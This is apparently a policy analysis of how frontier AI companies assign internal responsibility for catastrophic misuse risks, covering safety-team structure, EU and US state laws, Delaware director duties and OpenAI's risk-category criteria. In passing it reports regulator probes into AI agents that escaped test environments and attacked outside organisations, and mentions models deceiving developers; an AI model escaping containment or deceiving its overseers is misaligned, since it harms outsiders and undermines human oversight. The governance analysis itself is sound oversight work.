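A central team can see combinations of abilities that specialists might miss. For example, a model that is only fairly good at finding software flaws but can work unaided for days could make a larger attack possible than a model that is better at finding flaws but needs constant help. A cyber specialist might approve the first model based on its skill at finding flaws, and an autonomy specialist might see nothing alarming in its ability to work alone. Someone has to consider what an attacker could do with both abilities.

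The same applies to safeguards. In the invented case, an engineer loosened a classifier and nobody repeated the tests, because each group looked after only its own safeguard. A central team could maintain the estimate of total residual risk and reassess it whenever any part changed. It could also ensure "high" means roughly the same amount of danger in biology as in cybersecurity, which is difficult when separate groups set their own tests.

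A central team can also be more independent. People who build a product want to release it, and their managers usually judge them on whether they do. Testers with a different manager have less to lose by reporting a bad result. A central team is also easy to identify as responsible for a decision. The Next Web argues that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to the old team as responsible for the decision on a critical model, though under the company's rules the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. Outsiders are also more likely to notice when a company closes a team than when it cuts responsibilities spread across many jobs.

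OpenAI's history shows that a separate team can still be weak. Its Preparedness team lost three leaders between July 2024 and July 2026. Fortune reported that its Superalignment team, set up to work on controlling AI smarter than humans, never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. Later that year it also disbanded its AGI readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. A separate team is easy to cut when a company wants to look lean, because it has its own name and budget. Altman had been telling staff to drop "side quests" before the Preparedness report appeared.

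Independence also requires that staff feel able to object. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 fear their dismissal will discourage others from objecting. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns.

### The case for subject owners

Biological and cyber risks require different expertise. Judging whether a model's advice would fix a failed laboratory procedure takes years of lab experience, which doesn't help in judging whether attack code would work on a well-defended network. A central team can hire both kinds of specialist, but its head will lack expertise in at least one of the fields and may have to trust the specialists' judgment.

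Owners inside the building teams can also act on what they find. If the person who discovers a gap in the classifier works with the engineers who maintain it, they can close the gap that afternoon. A central tester has to write a report and persuade another manager to make time for the fix. The Next Web describes this as the known weakness of central risk teams, where people can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. It adds that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason, though it names none of them and gives no results.

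This arrangement fits Schuett's proposal that the people closest to a model should own its risks. But he also wanted a separate risk management team to advise and monitor them. Without one, a subject owner who builds a safeguard also judges whether it is good enough. Even an honest owner may test only for the attacks the safeguard was designed to stop.

OpenAI and the press describe a Preparedness team that measured dangers and helped to design safeguards against them. Moving the design work to subject owners makes sense, since they can build and repair the safeguards. But measurement still needs a small central group to set the thresholds, combine the results across subjects and demand another test if necessary before a report goes to the SAG. The SAG can't easily do this itself, because it works from other people's reports and may miss a risk that none of them covers.

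OpenAI's current structure could fit this design, with Jain at the centre and subject leaders under her. That depends on whether she has her own staff to check the leaders' conclusions, or only a weekly meeting where they report to her.

### What evidence would decide it

The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. This is a reasonable test of the company's candour but a poor test of how it organises its teams. In early August 2026, days after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its cyber capabilities. That could mean that the new arrangement works, or that OpenAI was still relying on the old team's measurements. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The attack on Hugging Face is not clear evidence against distributed teams either, because it happened before the reported break-up.

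Internal records would be more informative. For each warning about a model, OpenAI could record who raised it, who had the power to act and how long it took before a safeguard changed. If subject ownership works as its supporters expect, that time should fall and fewer warnings should go unanswered. If a central team notices more, the failures after a split should cluster in risks that span subjects, such as cyber skill combined with autonomy, or in cases where one team changed a safeguard and the other teams didn't repeat their tests.

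The company could also test subject leaders' independence by giving the same results to a leader and to a qualified reviewer from outside that leader's part of the company. Each would rate the danger without seeing the other's rating. Occasional differences would be normal. If the leaders consistently gave lower ratings, and later misuse showed that the reviewers were more accurate, the company would have a strong reason to move the final assessment to a central team.

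Comparing OpenAI's published safety reports from before and after July 2026 would be much less reliable, because much else changed at the same time. The company got a new head of safety, merged safety with research and tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Infobae reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, resigned in early October. A thinner report on the next model might therefore reflect his departure rather than any change to the Preparedness team.

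## What do laws and official codes demand of executives and directors?

Most laws on advanced AI let a company choose who is responsible for catastrophic misuse risks, provided it publishes a description of its arrangements. Under the European Union's more demanding code of practice, executives who run research or products should manage the risk, and a separate executive should monitor their work. Several other instruments call for a board committee but let the company choose who is responsible for the risk.

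| Instrument | Legal force | Does it require a risk owner? | Does it require a board committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with a binding law | Yes, by post, though a company may propose another arrangement | Yes, or another independent body, with the same flexibility |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 1, 2026 | No, only a description of internal governance | No |
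| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | No, it follows California's model | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | No, only a description of internal governance | No, but it requires an outside auditor |
| Delaware company law | Binding on directors and officers | No | Not strictly, but the lack of one counts against directors |
| OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general | Binding on OpenAI alone | No | Yes, the SSC |
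| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Yes, an independent one |

### The European Union's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Act doesn't specify who inside a company should do this. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to supply the detail, and one of the ten commitments in its safety chapter is about allocating responsibility.

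The commitment divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee, or another independent body such as a council, oversees the company's risk management. Executives who run research or product development own the risk and delegate parts of it to the managers of particular research fields or products. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and carries out risk assessments. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar post, assures the board that the whole arrangement is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

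This is close to what Schuett proposed in 2023, except that the code lets several executives share ownership.

The code also lets signatories depart from the posts above. A signatory must define responsibilities clearly and allocate them across the organisation in a way that suits its structure. If it adopts those posts, it is presumed to have met this duty. A company that uses a different structure does not get this presumption and has to defend its choice.

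### Independence and resources under the code

The firmest rule on independence is that the executive who monitors a risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may create it. Under this rule Jared Kaplan, as Anthropic's chief science officer, could own the risk but not monitor it, even though his duties as Responsible Scaling Officer under version 2.2 looked much like monitoring. Anthropic would need someone else to monitor the risk to benefit from the presumption.

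Whoever monitors the risk has to be a member of the company's executive management. At OpenAI, the head of safety, Saachi Jain, is an obvious candidate, but the company hasn't said whether she is part of executive management. The Safety Advisory Group can't fill the role as a group, because the code calls for an individual executive.

OpenAI relies on its Irish subsidiary's board to oversee risk for EU purposes. The code defines a management body as one that sets the organisation's strategy, runs it day to day and supervises executive decisions. The Irish board can supervise the Irish company, but it may have little control over a training run in California.

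The code also requires management bodies to oversee how the company allocates staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. It is sensible to include computing power, given the Superalignment team's reported experience at OpenAI.

The requirements on culture are softer. Companies must promote a healthy attitude to risk, and Samwald and colleagues give examples of good signs: staff can challenge decisions, their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys find them comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These are indicators rather than separate duties, so a company that never surveys its staff hasn't necessarily broken the code.

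### What Brussels can see and enforce

A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. It must give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. For each model, it must also write a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk, lists foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification, and describes how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators.

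The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market. It can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith, but the company must still send without delay its reasons for proceeding. The Office does not approve the launch in advance, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta isn't on the list, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show that it does in some other way. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

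Signing has consequences because the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, according to *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require stronger safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's preferred first step, with these powers in reserve.

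The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For refusing information or access to a model, it is 1% or €7.5 million. The Commission can also make promises a company offers during an investigation binding, which is probably its most direct way to change who decides what inside a company. The fines fall on the company, so an executive who carelessly accepted a risk would face no EU fine under these provisions.

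The Commission sent its first formal information requests on August 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations during testing. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only the information requests.

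Those cases may depend on when the law begins to apply. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has much less power over important early judgements inside these companies, such as whether a model needs monitoring during training.

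### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

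California's *SB 53* requires the AI companies it covers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its processes. The law doesn't require a chief risk officer, a safety committee or a second person's approval, so a company that lets its chief executive decide alone can comply by describing that arrangement and following it.

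OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes this approach, and nothing in SB 53 obliges the company to add a named owner of biological risk.

The law's advantage is that it makes published promises enforceable. If a company's framework gives a safety officer a veto and the chief executive ignores it, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. These rules cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the penalty is small for them, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy could hurt it more.

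A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can easily break a framework that names one executive and sets a deadline for her decision, but it is almost impossible to violate one that refers only to "appropriate governance." California slightly reduces this problem by requiring companies to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders can at least notice when a specific promise disappears.

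In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

### What has to reach California's officers and directors

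SB 53 does require large developers to share internal reports from certain employees, and the company's responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. These employees must be able to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company must also update the employee every month on its investigation.

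If the employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. This deals with the weakness in Anthropic's earlier policy, under which a complaint about a decision could go to the executive who had approved it.

The channel covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluation researcher would qualify, but the engineer who loosened a classifier in the invented biology case might not, and neither might the product manager who asked him to.

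SB 53 requires companies to send directors whistleblower complaints, but not test results or safeguards reports. Unless a company's own rules require more, directors could receive every complaint on schedule without ever seeing the evidence behind a release. Complaints are also a poor substitute for regular reports because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to write it down.

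### New York copies the template and Illinois adds auditors

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and its final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. They also added a revenue test for large developers, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says narrows the group with the fullest duties.

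That alignment seems to have removed a requirement, in the bill New York legislators passed in June 2025, that a developer's safety protocol designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. This was weaker than naming a risk owner, since someone can be responsible for compliance without having any power to stop a release, but it would have given the state's attorney general a specific person to contact. The amended law appears to rely instead on California's broader description of internal governance. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, because private citizens cannot sue under it, as IRMI explains.

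Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It uses the same core template and strengthens internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework it requires must cover internal governance, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Companies must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

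The Illinois law's main innovation is an annual audit by an independent third party. Illinois is the first state to require one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The audits partly address the complaint about California, because an outsider will examine the company's records even if there has been no scandal. But Levi and colleagues describe audits of compliance, which don't assess whether a model is safe. If a framework gives the chief executive the final decision after a committee has reviewed the tests, an auditor can check that the committee met, received the results and sent advice before the decision. A company that did all this could pass even if the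 committee was badly chosen and the chief executive ignored its advice.

### Incident deadlines

These laws and the EU code also set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, which indirectly pressures companies to decide in advance who will make the report.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
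| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
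| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The Illinois figures come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The EU deadlines start when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident, and they apply even if it only suspects a reasonably likely causal link. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

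California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out a lot of misuse. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a developer loses control of a model that then causes injury, or in which a model deceives its developer. If analysts stop someone who is using a model to plan a biological attack, the company may not have to report it as a critical safety incident within 15 days, although it might still have to warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

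Under the EU code, a company may have to update its report on the model if such a near miss materially undermines its original justification for accepting the risk. The code also makes the response to serious incidents part of the risk owner's job. In the invented case, the analyst who noticed suspicious accounts would at least have an executive to tell, if the company had set up a way for his warning to reach that person.

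### A Delaware director's duty to monitor

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a stated public purpose, so their directors also have duties under Delaware's ordinary company law. Since the Caremark decision in 1996, those duties have included overseeing the company. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about central risks, or if they have such a system but consciously ignore its warnings.

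For years these claims almost always failed. The Delaware Supreme Court made them more credible in 2019 with its decision in Marchand v. Barnhill. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems. Managers had received alarming test results that did not appear in the board's minutes.

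Blue Bell's directors replied that the company followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this wasn't enough to dismiss the case. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors needed their own way to monitor it. Factory inspections did not show that anyone was informing the board.

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that managers reported on it only when they chose to. The audit committee had focused on financial risks. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

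The judge let the claims against Boeing's directors proceed because the board had no system of its own for demanding safety information. Regular board meetings and occasional safety updates were not enough. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Neither court found the directors liable. Both accepted the shareholders' allegations as true only to decide whether the cases could continue.

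Executives have a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems and report them upwards, usually within their own area of responsibility. A head of research who learned that a safeguard had failed and kept it from the chief executive could therefore face legal as well as professional consequences.

No court appears to have applied this duty to a developer of advanced AI models over catastrophic misuse. A shareholder could argue that preventing misuse is as central to a company that sells access to powerful models as preventing listeria is to an ice-cream maker. The companies' own frameworks describe these risks as potentially catastrophic, which would make it harder for directors to argue that they had thought the subject peripheral.

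Directors' best defense is that misuse is a crime committed by other people. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into customers' networks. The shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge was unimpressed by the directors but found no bad faith, and he stressed that they had not allowed the company to break the law. Courts are much more willing to punish directors for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging a business risk.

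The new state laws weaken that defence, because developers now have legal duties specifically about catastrophic risk. A board that never checked whether the company followed its own framework would look more like Blue Bell's board than it would have in 2024. Even so, the board's duty sets a low standard. If a committee meets regularly, receives reports and keeps minutes, most claims that the board had no system will fail, even if the committee's members understand little of what they read. Shareholders must also show bad faith, and any money normally goes to the company, not to the victims of an attack.

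### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

OpenAI accepted more specific obligations in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its restructuring. Both have authority over the nonprofit that controls the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit's board keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a release.

The terms are also meant to make the committee independent of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a promise that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. The chair of the SSC has to be one of these directors, which gives the chair less reason to worry about the company's share price. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes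 in its governance.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. On safety and security, however, the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) requires OpenAI's board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This includes the actions and decisions of members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

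That rule addresses the conflict of interest behind many arguments for a veto, but only at board level. The chief executive can still weigh a competitor's launch date before the directors get involved. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because directors who delayed a safety measure for commercial reasons could say the delay served the mission.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's formal authority to stop a release partly addresses that criticism. Actually stopping one would be better evidence, though outsiders might never learn that it had happened.

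### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code but are not among the six companies.

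Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team should check that these controls work and make sure any problems are fixed. An independent auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board should oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure the company deals with what they find.

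The direct reporting line from auditors to directors resembles the one Schuett wanted for internal audit and is more specific than anything in SB 53. But the accord lets the companies choose the auditor and testing method, though they plan to meet regularly to develop common standards. A company could hire a sympathetic evaluator, ask it a narrow question and still claim to have kept its promise.

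The accord also has no equivalent of the EU code's risk owner. The internal team checks the controls and the board committee makes sure problems are fixed, but neither has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could adopt all four layers and still leave that decision to the executive most eager to launch.

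## Which misuse risks reach senior leaders, and which stay with product teams?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep a short list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Senior leaders review a risk on the list when a model comes close to a threshold. Product, engineering and trust-and-safety staff handle most other misuse under standing policies, including fraud, harassment and, at OpenAI, most political manipulation. Executives can take an interest in any of these, but the safety frameworks don't require them to review them, so which risks reach senior leaders depends largely on how risks get onto the list.

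### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which mostly concerns loss of control. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria in the table. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. The table's examples are illustrations, except for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI itself discusses.

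| Criterion | What OpenAI asks | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can someone trace the steps from the model's help to severe harm? | Fears with no identified mechanism, such as a model that somehow makes society collapse |
| Measurable | Can testers build an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for that harm? | Dangers that the company cannot test properly, such as nuclear weapons work |
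| Severe | Could a plausible attack kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage? | Harassment, and any kind of attack whose worst plausible case stays below that floor |
| Net new | Was this harm out of reach, at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost, with the tools of 2021? | Harm that people could already do just as easily without advanced AI |
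| Instantaneous or irremediable | Do people feel the harm at once, or is there no workable way to repair it? | Slow damage that society could still correct |

A risk must meet every criterion to be on the list. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its main list, even though nuclear weapons could easily meet the severity test. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that building a weapon also requires fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and tests the refusals.

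OpenAI put nuclear risks on a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that it can't yet measure well or that might weaken its other safeguards. Staff develop threat models and tests for these, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the results of periodic reviews. Risks on the second list therefore still get some attention from senior safety staff, but there is no such route for risks on neither list.

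The "net new" criterion excludes less than it appears to, because an old kind of harm can count as new if a model makes it much cheaper. Criminals sent plenty of fraudulent emails in 2021, but if a model lets one person write a million convincing, personal messages for a few hundred dollars, the harm is new at that cost. Whoever describes the scenario can therefore influence whether it qualifies. An advantage of the fixed date is that a danger can't drop off the list merely because competitors have since released equally dangerous models.

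It is less clear who applies the criteria. OpenAI describes a broad assessment that draws on outside experts and the US government, but doesn't name anyone responsible for proposing a new category. Adding one would change the framework, so the proposal would presumably go through the SAG to the chief executive. Constantin reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the criteria could also change soon.

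### A listed risk can still stay routine

OpenAI's framework also covers only some deployments. A new or updated deployment qualifies if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risk. OpenAI's examples of qualifying deployments include every frontier model it plans to release and any major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. A small update to a model that the SAG has already reviewed normally needs no new review.

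This saves a lot of work, but somebody has to notice when a change isn't small. When the engineer in the invented biology case loosened the classifier, he may have made the existing Safeguards Report out of date, in which case the framework would apply again. But he saw the change as a product fix, and the SAG can only rule on changes that someone brings to it.

The word "frontier" can have a similar effect. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told them that companies have used technical definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models. OpenAI may still have reviewed GPT-4.1 internally, but outsiders couldn't check without a report.

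### How Anthropic and Google choose

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applies "catastrophic risk" to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, without setting a numerical threshold. It says it uses the term in its plain sense and covers legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns.

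The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show more clearly what reaches senior leaders. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. For that threshold, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and asks whether the model could replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world.

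Without a death threshold, Anthropic's staff can treat an unusual danger as catastrophic before anyone estimates the deaths. They can also exclude a danger without breaking a rule that an outsider could point to. For example, an attack that killed 200 people would be terrible, but staff could exclude it because it would hardly destabilise global systems.

According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers a wide range of risks and picks the areas where significant or severe ones seem most likely. For each area, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. That set becomes a "critical capability level", Google's term for its main threshold. The misuse areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

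Google DeepMind (2025) said it defined its critical levels to pick out the threats that need the most rigorous governance. In April 2026 Google added a lower set of levels for significant risks that might appear before a model reaches a critical level. It calls these "tracked capability levels", though OpenAI uses "tracked" for its most serious category. Google applies its process for reducing and accepting risk to them proportionately, so a danger need not be among the most severe to get a formal assessment. So far the lower levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models. Cyberattacks and manipulation have only critical levels, although Google may add lower ones later.

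### An attack with 200 deaths

Judged only by the harm it causes, an attack that kills 200 people would meet one of OpenAI's two thresholds for severe harm but not the other. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework sets it at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

But OpenAI lists capabilities rather than individual attacks. A capability meets the severity criterion if some plausible attack in that area would cause severe harm, and the same tests then apply to smaller attacks that use that capability. The kind of attack therefore matters as much as the number of deaths. Three invented attacks, each killing 200 people in one incident, illustrate this.

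| Attack | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Who would review the risk before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known chemical weapon with the model's help | The harm is below the floor, but the model has reached the "high" threshold for biology and chemistry | Above the floor; tier 2 of 3 for such weapons | The SAG, then the chief executive or a delegate |
| Skilled hackers shut down hospitals with modest help from the model | The harm is below the floor, and the model is below "high" for cybersecurity | Above the floor; tier 1 of 3 for cyberattacks | The SAG sees the test results and may recommend no action; OpenAI must still justify accepting the risk |
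| Someone builds a large conventional bomb with the model's help | The harm is below the floor, and no Tracked Category covers it | Above the floor, but in none of the four listed risk categories | Probably product and platform safety staff, under usage policies |

Senior leaders review the chemical attack under both frameworks. A model that can help a novice poison 200 people may also be able to help someone poison thousands, so OpenAI has good reason to treat the two risks together.

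The lower harm floor might make a difference for the hospital attack, because OpenAI would have to justify the remaining risk in writing, and the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board could question its reasons. But OpenAI didn't lower the capability thresholds along with the harm floor. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons has the same wording as "high" in the older framework, and tier 2 for cyberattacks is very similar to the older "high". A model that gives only modest help with cyberattacks is in tier 1 and could pass through review with little discussion.

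The bomb is the most awkward case. It would kill four times as many people as the newer minimum requires, but it isn't among the risks OpenAI says the framework currently addresses, which are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A lawyer could argue that the general definition of systemic risk still covers a bomb, but someone would have to make that argument because there is no tier for bombs that testers could report against.

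The older floor also includes grave injuries, while the newer one mentions only deaths and financial damage. A chemical release that killed 20 people, blinded 3,000 and did little property damage would therefore meet only the older floor. OpenAI could still treat the release as severe, because it introduces the newer figures with the word "including". It would be simpler to count grave injuries in both documents.

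Neither floor depends on probability. Suppose OpenAI's specialists estimate a 2% chance per year of an attack that kills 200 people and a 0.02% chance per year of one that kills 5,000. The expected toll is 200 × 0.02 = 4 deaths a year from the smaller attack and 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1 from the larger. Only the larger attack meets the older floor, even though the smaller one has four times the expected toll.

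This may not be a mistake, because estimates for rare attacks are very uncertain. If the true chance of the larger attack is ten times higher, its expected toll exceeds the smaller one's. A company also can't learn from repeated disasters of that size. But the example shows that a harm floor alone is a poor way to decide which risks matter, and OpenAI says in both frameworks that its assessments involve wider judgement.

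### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

Persuasion was one of the original categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, so a high enough score could block a release. OpenAI removed it on April 15, 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the replacements: the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns. Goldman and Kahn report that, as a result, OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people.

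The change moved the work to a lower level of the organisation and to a later stage. The platform safety teams, which OpenAI (2025) had already put in charge of usage policies, would now handle most of it. An unusually persuasive model would no longer need a Capabilities Report for that reason, and the framework would not require the chief executive to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's first reason was that the framework was for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. Its second was that many of the problems need solutions across society. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for showing where digital media came from, and its support for Florida and California bills on the same subject.

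OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity seems the most likely, since OpenAI referred to its definition of severe harm. Measurability would be a weak reason for removing persuasion from the framework entirely, because OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously. It put nuclear weapons there and could have done the same with persuasion.

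A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable. He considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn also mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model with a high persuasion score could therefore help people or mislead them. The same is true of biology, which OpenAI still keeps on its main list.

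Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue, but gave no evidence about its motives. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics at several policy institutes, said the decision "ignores context", since persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI or people in authoritarian states. Bogen worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems begin to approach it.

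Radsch's objection is the hardest to answer. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic losses. A manipulated election may cause none of these immediately, but the damage could still be large and difficult to reverse. If a threshold for severe harm doesn't count political damage, persuasion won't qualify, however powerful the models become, unless someone can connect it to deaths or economic losses.

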